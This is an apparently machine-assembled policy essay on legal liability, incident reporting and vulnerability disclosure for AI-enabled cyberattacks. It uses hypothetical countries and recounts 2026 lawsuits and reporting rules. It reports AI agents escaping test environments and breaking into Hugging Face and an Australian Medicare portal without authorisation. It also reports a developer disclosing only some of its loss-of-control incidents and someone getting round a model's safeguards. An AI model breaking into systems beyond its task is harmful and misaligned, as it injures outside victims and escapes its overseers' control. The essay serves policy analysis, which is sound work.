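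*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. A shutdown would protect C as much as California if the model ran on the developer's servers. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue an order the following week to prepare agencies for them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Nothing had become law by then, though the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting".

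LawAI has proposed amendments to SB 53 that would require a developer to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, any escape from its controls and any disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not harm followed. A company can observe these events, so it would not first have to decide whether catastrophic risk had increased. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including unreleased ones. The developer would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This would have mattered in Anthropic's case, where victims waited months because nobody had looked for incidents.

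Even these amendments would leave C out. LawAI's proposal would let California share reports with the federal government and other American states, and send alerts to other developers exposed to the same flaw. Arnold and Llerena go a little further and recommend sharing selected information with close allies of the United States. A poor country with no such alliance would still depend on someone choosing to warn it. California could fix this with little effort by letting its emergency office warn the cyber agency of any country where a report identifies a victim.

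The federal government has acted mainly without new statutes. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, as Lawfare recounts, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The White House has also set up a process that encourages companies to share proprietary models before release. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* notes that the process excludes open-source models and that much of it is secret. C therefore cannot find out whether anyone involved considers foreign waterworks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and create a public register of large developers.

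Britain has no comparable statute for frontier developers. In July, HSF Kramer expected the country's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to expand the reporting duties of organisations that suffer attacks.

### Reports from victims and manufacturers

Warnings can also come from the operators that are attacked. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, operators in sectors such as energy, water and health must report significant incidents to a national authority. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These duties apply whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent. If the attackers accessed personal data, the victim must also notify the data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible.

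If C were an EU member, its water utility would have to warn the national authority on the first day, long before a developer's deadline under the Code or SB 53. The authority would pass the warning to other affected member states, but it would have no equivalent duty to warn countries outside the EU.

The victim of an attack can seldom tell which AI model was used, as Hugging Face found. The developer may see many suspicious commands in its logs without knowing whether they did any damage. Victims report to national cyber authorities under NIS2, while developers report to the AI Office under the AI Act, so someone has to compare the two sets of reports before either is much help in finding the source.

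Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. They must also inform affected users.

This law may help C more than the AI Act does. Its reporting duty applies wherever the exploitation happens, so if attackers used an unknown flaw in a Siemens controller in C, Siemens would have to report the flaw in Europe once it had reliable evidence of the exploitation. Users in C run the same controller and could benefit from the warning and the fix.

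This law has two gaps for AI developers. A developer that uses its model to find a flaw in someone else's product has no duty to report it, because the developer is not the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the flaw only once a "malicious actor" has exploited it. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI told the vendor, though this law did not require it to. It is debatable whether the vendor then had to report the flaw, because an agent trying to score well on a test may not be a malicious actor.

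### Should the duties fall on developers or on those who use agents?

In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) criticise the EU's approach for relying too much on developers and too little on the people and organisations that deploy AI agents. They want the EU to monitor agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American frontier models.

The criticism is reasonable, because whoever deploys an agent decides what it can connect to, what it is told to do and who monitors it. The developer of an open-weight model knows none of this. The AI Act's duties on organisations that use AI apply mostly to listed high-risk purposes such as hiring, and the EU has postponed many of the high-risk rules. If a firm's badly supervised agent entered a foreign clinic's network, the firm might have no duty under the Act to report it. Likewise, in the accident at Britain's AI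 Security Institute, the testers, not the developer, chose to give the model internet access.

Rules for deployers nevertheless work best on people who intend to obey them, and the gang in B will not file a report. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few and publicly known, and one change to a hosted model protects every possible target at once. Most of the 2026 test accidents also happened in developers' own evaluations, where the developer was the deployer. The EU has another reason to keep the developers' duties because it depends on American models, and a European company that rents one cannot inspect its training or read the logs on the developer's servers.

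It makes sense to give each party the duties it has the information to fulfil. The developer can test the model's hacking ability, watch for misuse where it hosts the model, and report what it finds in its logs. The deployer can limit the agent's permissions, keep a record of its actions, and report when the agent enters a system it was not meant to access.

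## Can victims abroad take a developer to court?

A fine under the EU's or California's AI law goes to public funds, so the residents of C who fell ill would get nothing from it. They and their water utility would have to sue the developer for compensation. The victims would probably lose if criminals had misused the developer's model, because it would be hard to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the attack. They would have a good case if the developer's own agent had escaped from a test, but they still might not recover everything they lost.

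No foreign victim of an AI-enabled attack is publicly known to have won damages from a developer, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about gas leaks, guns and computer worms. From here on, we assume that A is the United States and that the developer is headquartered in California.

### Which court, and whose law?

The utility would find it easiest to sue at home, in C. Many countries let their courts hear a claim about damage on their territory, even against a foreign company. The developer could reply that it never did anything in C. It could also ignore the case and contest the judgment only when the utility tried to collect in California.

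A court in California has power over a company based there, but American judges may decline a case that a foreign court is much better placed to hear. Gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, and India's government sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States. In 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the claims to India, where the plant and most of the witnesses were. The company settled there in 1989 for $470 million.

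After a test accident, the most important evidence would be in California, where the developer keeps its logs and employs the engineers who built the test network. The developer would therefore have a weaker argument than Union Carbide had for sending the case abroad. The developer's terms of service may limit where customers can sue, but they do not bind a utility that never opened an account.

The court must then decide which country's law to apply, which need not be its own. Courts in the EU usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. A California judge would compare California's interests with those of the place where the damage occurred, and might apply the law of either.

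The choice can decide the case. If C were an EU member, the EU's new rules on defective products would apply to software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under those rules, a victim does not have to prove carelessness, and a criminal's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. But the residents would have to show that the model was defective, and a model isn't defective merely because a criminal used it. The utility could not use these rules, since only individuals can claim. The rules also would not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test, because the developer never put it on the market.

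### Carelessness, and the criminal in between

In most countries the utility would have to prove negligence, starting with a duty of care. American courts do not usually require anyone to protect strangers from other people's crimes, but they make exceptions for someone whose own conduct increased the danger. The utility would argue that the developer increased the danger by renting out an agent capable of hacking. A judge might hesitate to accept this, because every computer on the internet is a possible target and the duty would have no obvious limit. This difficulty disappears if the harm came from an accident during the developer's own testing, because the developer's own activity then caused it.

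The utility must next show that the developer fell short of reasonable care. If a gang used false names and passed sensible checks, that would not prove much, but three weeks of unanswered alerts about its account would be strong evidence of carelessness. A test network with an open connection is easier to criticise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) predicts that the next organisation in OpenAI's position will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

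A claim over misuse is most likely to fail on causation. The developer would argue that the attackers could have done the same with another model, which may be true if an open-weight model of similar skill was available. Courts also sometimes hold that a deliberate crime breaks the link between earlier carelessness and the harm, but they are less likely to do so when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's keys and address on the counter would probably still bear some of the responsibility for a burglary, because burglary is the risk that made leaving them there careless.

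A case in Florida may show how American judges will treat AI developers on this point. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Action News Jax, the complaint refers to two shootings whose alleged gunmen had reportedly used ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. If the court holds that the gunmen's own decisions do not clear OpenAI of liability, C's utility could cite that ruling. It could also argue that an agent that breaks into a network contributes more to a crime than a chatbot that answers questions.

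After a test accident, the developer has no criminal to blame and might argue instead that the AI agent acted on its own. A recent California law, explained in the law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), generally prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously. The utility would still have to prove that the developer was careless, and could recover less if it was careless too.

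### What the victims could recover and collect

Californian courts compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but mostly not for income lost by a business that suffered neither. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from local businesses that lost customers when a leaking gas storage site drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. By that reasoning, the residents could recover their medical bills and the utility could recover the cost of its wrecked pumps, but a café that closed for four days would get nothing. If the agent had only corrupted the utility's software, the two sides would dispute whether that was property damage.

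A utility that won in C would still need a Californian court to recognise the judgment, unless the developer had assets in C. California generally recognises foreign judgments for money. Its courts refuse if the foreign court system is unfair or the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the company, and they may refuse if the winner obtained the judgment by fraud. Courts in Ecuador ordered the oil company Chevron to pay $9.5 billion for pollution in the Amazon. In 2014 a judge in New York barred the plaintiffs' side from enforcing that judgment in the United States, after finding that their lawyers had obtained it by fraud.

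The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 would not help C much. The United States has signed but not ratified it. In injury cases, the convention's main rule covers judgments from the country where the harmful act took place, wherever the harm occurred. The developer would say that it made all its mistakes in California. The utility could avoid the problem by suing in California from the start, if it could pay American lawyers and persuade the judge to keep the case.

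### When C's government can sue

A foreign government can sue in American courts if the United States recognises it and is not at war with it. C's best claim would be for damage to its own property, such as the pumps if the state owned them. Its claim for the cost of the water tankers would be weaker, although international law counts that cost as C's own loss, because many American courts do not let a government recover the cost of ordinary emergency services from whoever made them necessary.

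C would also find it difficult to sue on its residents' behalf. American states may do this, but courts have been reluctant to let foreign governments do the same. A 1985 Indian law made the government the sole representative of the Bhopal victims, which allowed it to negotiate their settlement.

Mexico's case against American gun makers is the closest parallel to a suit over criminal misuse of AI. Mexico argued that the companies knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug cartels. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case. A statute shields the gun industry from most such suits, and the Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided illegal sales. The statute doesn't protect AI developers, so C could plead ordinary negligence, which Mexico largely could not. But C is unlikely to win by alleging that a developer "aided" criminals if the developer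 only failed to stop them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards.

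Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the state's two legal claims. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return money or property it obtained improperly. He also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company.

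The size of that penalty depends on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000, while counting one per defendant for each of a million misled customers would make it $5 billion.

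OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That would be a weak defence in an ordinary negligence case. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

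The suit is at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November.

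The complaint mentions attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", but the case would not compensate those governments. They would benefit if the judge ordered OpenAI to seal its test networks. Four advocacy groups brought a similar case in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also seeks court orders rather than damages.

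C's utility may have trouble getting evidence from a developer. California's attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A foreign utility has fewer powers than a state prosecutor. It can use broad American pretrial disclosure if it sues in the United States, and federal law lets parties to a case abroad ask an American court for evidence held in the United States. Either route could take months or years.

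### Australia's response

Australia has the best-documented official inquiry outside the United States. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

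No lawsuit over the Medicare hack has been reported. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's department examined reporting duties and criminal offences. The government wants to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

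A civil claim over the accident would achieve little for Australia, even though OpenAI ran the agent, no criminal was involved, and the government would be suing over its own system. Its loss consists mainly of staff time spent investigating and repairing the portal, and American lawyers could easily cost more than that. Most of the known test accidents have done limited damage too, so developers have little to fear from victims' lawsuits, even where the victims would win.

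### Criminal law and an agent that acts unasked

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. The Act can cover a computer abroad if its use affects American commerce or communications. The gang in B would be guilty even though the agent did the work because, as Alston & Bird explain, the necessary intent lies with the people who gave the instructions.

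When an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to, there may be nobody with criminal intent. The agent cannot have it in law, because the law treats AI as software or property, without a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this a responsibility gap, in which nobody is criminally responsible for the harm.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be prosecuted under the Act's provision on recklessly causing damage. They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software and leaves it a path to the internet. They also cite Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although he gave the program no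 further directions after releasing it.

The argument has a serious weakness. The provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and thereby recklessly causes damage, so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to attack practice targets. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

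A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the developer had seen its agents enter outside systems and let the test continue. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts can also treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the facts as knowing them. A clear demand to stop may also strengthen the case. Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI browser that kept entering customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. The judge applied the existing law on computer access and ordered Perplexity to stop, though the order is on hold during an appeal.

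The Act also lets victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must prove a violation, including the required intent, and the Act excludes claims for negligently designed software. After an accident, the Act would add little to an ordinary negligence claim by C's utility.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises the same obstacle. Its basic offence requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap where a company was only negligent or reckless in releasing or containing a system. A more serious offence covers acts that damage human welfare in any country, including by disrupting a water supply. It requires only recklessness about the damage, but the accused must know that the act was unauthorised. An engineer who believed the agent was confined to a practice network would not have known it was doing anything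 unauthorised.

Krook proposes making developers strictly liable, without proof of intent, for crimes that involve public harm or systemic risks. That would close the gap, but it could punish a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution and give it a reason to hide accidents. A narrower offence of recklessly testing an agent without adequate containment would fit the facts better, because it would punish a decision that people made. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record who approved reduced safeguards and why, and those records would be the main evidence.

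### Schemes that pay without proof of fault

Tran looks to vaccine and nuclear schemes for alternatives to lawsuits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* identifies elements that a scheme for AI might combine: liability without fault, a collective fund, a single party to receive claims, and an arrangement for countries to share the largest losses. It deliberately proposes no specific institution.

Nuclear power offers the most developed model. American companies hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy private insurance, then limited to $50–65 million, and added federal backing. In Europe, the Paris Convention and its supplementary treaty provide three layers of money. Tran gives the minimums as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states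 together, or €1.5 billion in all.

A victim of a nuclear accident has to show that it caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Victims must bring all claims against the reactor's operator, even if terrorists caused the accident, and in the courts of the country where it happened. Property claims generally expire after ten years, but many member countries allow 30 years for injury claims.

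Applied to AI, the rule on terrorists would remove C's greatest difficulty, which is that a criminal acted between the developer and the harm. The rule on courts might help less, because if the accident "happened" at the developer's servers, C's residents would have to sue in A, though they would not have to prove negligence there. Tran also doubts that a single party can sensibly be held liable for a product that many firms adapt and resell, since a small company in a poor country could not bear the risk. This objection is weaker for a hosted frontier model, because its developer is easy to identify and usually has far more money than the firms that rent the model.

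During the Covid-19 pandemic, international programmes paid people injured by vaccines without requiring them to go to court, including in war zones and countries with weak courts. Governments had good reason to support these programmes because everyone gained from quick vaccination. Tran finds it harder to justify public money for AI companies, which would keep their profits while taxpayers covered part of the harm. The case for public money is stronger where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly, as A would if its own agencies used the model.

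### A loss of $500 million under each system

Suppose the attack spreads to many utilities in C and causes $500 million in losses. Illness accounts for $100 million and damaged equipment for $150 million. Businesses without water lose the other $250 million in income, and a California court would probably not make the developer pay for that lost income. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only if the victims have succeeded at every earlier stage.

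| Fault-based claim | Misuse by criminals | Escape from a test |
|---|---|---|
| The court hears the case | 80% | 80% |
| The developer owed a duty | 60% | 90% |
| It was careless | 50% | 80% |
| Its carelessness caused the loss | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of winning | 12% | 52% |
| Average award, if a win brings $250 million | $30 million | $130 million |
| Left after lawyers take a third | $20 million | $86 million |

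On average, the victims would keep compensation worth 4% of their losses after misuse and 17% after a test accident. Even if they were certain to win, they would keep $167 million, a third of what they lost.

Now suppose a scheme pays all proven losses up to $400 million, regardless of fault. The developer's insurer pays the first $200 million, a pool funded by all large developers pays the next $100 million, and A's government pays the last $100 million. Whether criminals or an escaped agent caused the harm, the victims get 80 cents for each dollar they lost and bear the remaining $100 million themselves.

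Which losses the scheme covers can matter more than its cap. If it excluded lost income, the insurer and the pool would pay the other $250 million in full, A's government would pay nothing, and no one would compensate the businesses for the income they lost.

In a much larger disaster, the cap would favour the developer. If the same kinds of loss came to $5 billion, the scheme would pay 8 cents per dollar, while a successful lawsuit could be worth $2.5 billion before lawyers' fees if the developer could pay. A country that joins such a scheme should therefore be wary of giving up its residents' right to sue a reckless developer.

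### Objections to strict liability

Developers would object that strict liability discourages useful work. A model might help a thousand utilities repair their software and still cost its developer $200 million because one criminal misused it. The developer might refuse to serve C as a result. This objection is strong for misuse, and it is a reason to spread most of the cost across a pool. It is much weaker for test accidents, because a developer can reduce that cost by sealing its networks. If an insurer expected one accident every 50 years to use up its $200 million layer, the basic premium would be $4 million a year, and the insurer could charge careless developers more.

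Some losses may be too large to insure. The advocacy groups' complaint cites Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Tran notes that Lloyd's of London has begun to insure smaller AI risks. Cyberattacks are harder to insure because a single flaw shared by many systems can produce claims in many countries on the same day. Nuclear liability schemes limit what the insurer must pay and have governments cover the next layer of losses. Victims bear any loss above the last layer, as they would if they won in court against a bankrupt developer.

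Open-weight developers may be beyond the reach of any scheme. Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, and its developer may work in a country that has not joined. Nuclear liability has the same membership gap, because China belongs to neither main treaty system. Until states linked those two systems in the late 1980s, members of one did not cover victims in the other. The EU's product rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

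A fund could still pay C's residents even if no one could identify the model used, as long as the residents could prove the attack and their losses. Companies that sell AI services or rent out computing power in member countries could finance it. They would object, with some justification, to paying for harm done with a competitor's free model. Governments could partly address that objection by contributing to the fund themselves and by charging open-weight developers that do business in their territory a fee before they release a model.

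## Who should be warned first, and who should get defensive models?

A compensation fund would pay C's residents only after the pumps had stopped. They would be better off if the utility had repaired its controllers before the attack. Whether it can do so in time depends on when its engineers hear about a flaw, and on whether they or the manufacturer have a model good enough to find others. Developers, manufacturers and the American government make most of the decisions about who gets warnings and models, usually without consulting anyone in C.

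### How coordinated disclosure works

Someone who finds a flaw in a product normally tells the manufacturer first, in private, because only the manufacturer can properly repair it. The manufacturer confirms the flaw and prepares a repair. If other companies use the same code, the finder or a national cyber agency tells them too, and they all agree on a date to release their repairs together. The finder publishes the technical details on that day or some weeks later. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Many set a deadline so that a manufacturer can't ignore them. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, usually allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

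Secrecy helps before a repair is available because a gang could use the details to build an attack, while C's utility could not use them to rewrite the controller's software. Once the repair is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the manufacturer changed, so silence mainly harms operators who don't realise how urgent the repair is. Secrecy also makes little sense if attackers already know the flaw, because a warning would let the utility take the controller off the internet without waiting for a repair.

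The details of a flaw may leak before everyone has installed the repair. In 2008 the American researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. It affected many companies' products, so the companies prepared their repairs in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details for a month. But knowing that a serious flaw existed and being able to study the repair was enough for one of them to guess it in public, and the details were out within two weeks.

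Governments should get no special priority in the order of warning. In June 2017, Google's researchers told Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws. Intel warned a small group of customers, which according to the Wall Street Journal included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. The US government's cyber response team learned of the flaws from press reports in January 2018. Intel told Congress it had informed only companies that could help protect users. By that reasoning, a developer whose model finds a flaw in C's pump controllers should first tell the manufacturer, wherever it is, and utilities in A and C should get the fix on the same day.

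### Laws that give the home state an early look

Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide network products there to report any security flaw in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also forbids people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's manufacturer. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore tell Siemens about an unpublished flaw in a pump controller but could not give the details to a foreign government's cyber agency.

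Few manufacturers can write, test and release a fix in two days. The ministry therefore learns of flaws that are still unpatched wherever the product is used, and it could pass them to the state's hackers. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the rule's first full year in effect. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, which doesn't show that the ministry handed over any particular flaw.

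The rule's effect on researchers is clearer. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that software all over the world uses to keep logs, and reported it to Log4j's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry heard about it roughly two weeks later and suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The report had helped protect American hospitals as well as Chinese ones, but the suspension gives other engineers a good reason to tell the ministry first.

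Chinese defenders have also lost some early information about software flaws. Microsoft gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases the fixes, so that they can prepare. In 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software raised suspicions of a leak from that programme, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China.

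The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much narrower than the Chinese rule. It requires manufacturers to report only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so the authorities seldom learn about flaws that no attacker knows about. The risk of a leak would add up quickly if other countries copied China instead. If 50 governments demanded details of a flaw within 48 hours, and each had a 1% chance of leaking them before a fix was ready, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 40%.

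### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

An AI developer that finds a weakness in an encryption algorithm has no single manufacturer to warn. Two American developers faced this problem in the autumn of 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently come across weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves, because they lie in the mathematics and not in any one program. They do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

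Everyone else found out in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They did not identify the companies or the discoveries (Robinson, 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, and eight technology companies backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the eight but did not confirm their part in the discoveries until three days later, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

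Britain knew about the discovery before the public did. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Neither the date when the NCSC was told nor a list of the other governments told is public.

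The NSA may have known about the discovery for two months. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of the two said Anthropic's pause began in October. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has disputed such reports. Even if the sources are right, a pause in October does not show when the discovery was made, and the companies are withholding their exact timelines.

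The developers are also withholding their methods, and nobody involved has named the algorithms or explained whether the findings break those algorithms or merely weaken the assumptions behind them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, blames this lack of explanation for a week of increasingly dire rumours. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, says Axios reported that the developers had privately given the agency a more worrying assessment than their public one. The two assessments are compatible, because a break that needs far more computing power is not an immediate threat, though a government planning for 2028 would want to know about it.

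On 30 November, Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing papers about theoretical attacks on two post-quantum algorithms. Outside cryptographers judged that these attacks do not endanger encryption in use. The secret findings are unrelated to these papers.

### Was it right to tell Washington first?

The secrecy has harmed poorly staffed countries more than rich ones. Suppose C's government has 400 systems to convert, 100 of which use the weak algorithm, and enough staff to convert ten a month. If the staff knew which algorithm was weak, they could protect those 100 systems in ten months. Working in random order, they would still have about half of the 100 left to convert after 20 months.

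Experts have tried to guess the undisclosed details, as they did in 2008. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which algorithms the NSA singled out in its guidance and inferred that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, in cryptographers' loose sense of the word. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, were affected. A capable attacker can read all of this as easily as C's engineers can, so withholding the details gives less protection than it seems to.

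There were still good reasons to go to the American government. The NSA employs enough mathematicians to check such a claim quickly. Publishing the algorithm's name would have shown every competent laboratory where to look. And C received the most useful advice, to switch to the new standards, on the same day as everyone else.

The NSA also breaks foreign codes. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". If he is right, C's water utility is probably safe from it, but an intelligence agency might now be able to read the messages of C's foreign ministry. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them, which nobody without access to secrets can answer. Friendly governments are also uneasy. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity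 apparatus*, report that European officials fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of their own security.

Soghoian wants cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to talk, and wants NIST, the civilian agency that sets American encryption standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. NIST would be more credible abroad because it does not intercept foreign communications. Its one statement, on 3 December, did not help much, since it named no algorithm and did not appear to address the private findings. A reasonable compromise would be to give foreign cyber agencies and the main software maintainers the algorithm's name, but not the method, as soon as someone had verified the discovery. They could then convert the most exposed systems first.

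The American government may instead be moving closer to the Chinese model. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering requiring AI companies to give it a "first look" at significant code-breaking results and requiring people who do sensitive work to hold security clearances. Some foreign cryptographers might then lose the right to read their own research. China's rule covers far more flaws, but it is at least a published law, whereas it is unclear who would enforce the NSA's proposals or under what authority.

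OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks the government is entitled to decide who sees such work and when. The joint statement is less accommodating. It says American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a two-month pause would use up most of the lead meant to give defenders time.

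### Who got Mythos

The question of who should get a powerful model for defence came up before the encryption findings. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. All 11 have their headquarters in the United States, and none runs a waterworks or a hospital.

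On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 unnamed countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools, so at most one in a thousand of them had this model.

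The numbers understate how many people benefited, because many partners make software that others depend on. When a manufacturer fixes a controller, every plant that uses it can install the fix. If Anthropic had one place left, giving it to the company that makes the pumps' controllers would do more for C's water supply than giving it to the utility. But the manufacturer can't find a reused password or a forgotten internet connection inside the utility's own network, and most attackers so far have used those weaknesses.

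Small organisations lacked an invitation and staff to deal with the results, and these were bigger obstacles than price. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, so a scan that read 20 million tokens and wrote 2 million would have cost $750. The $100 million in credits that Anthropic set aside would have paid for about 130,000 such scans.

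OpenAI has run a parallel programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026. Individual defenders and organisations can qualify by proving who they are. This opens access to many more people than a list of chosen partners would, but OpenAI can infer little about applicants' intentions from proof of identity, and attackers can steal verified accounts.

### The export directive of June 2026

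On 12 June, ten days after Anthropic expanded Glasswing, the American government showed that it could overrule the company's choices. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way round the safeguards, exposing abilities such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

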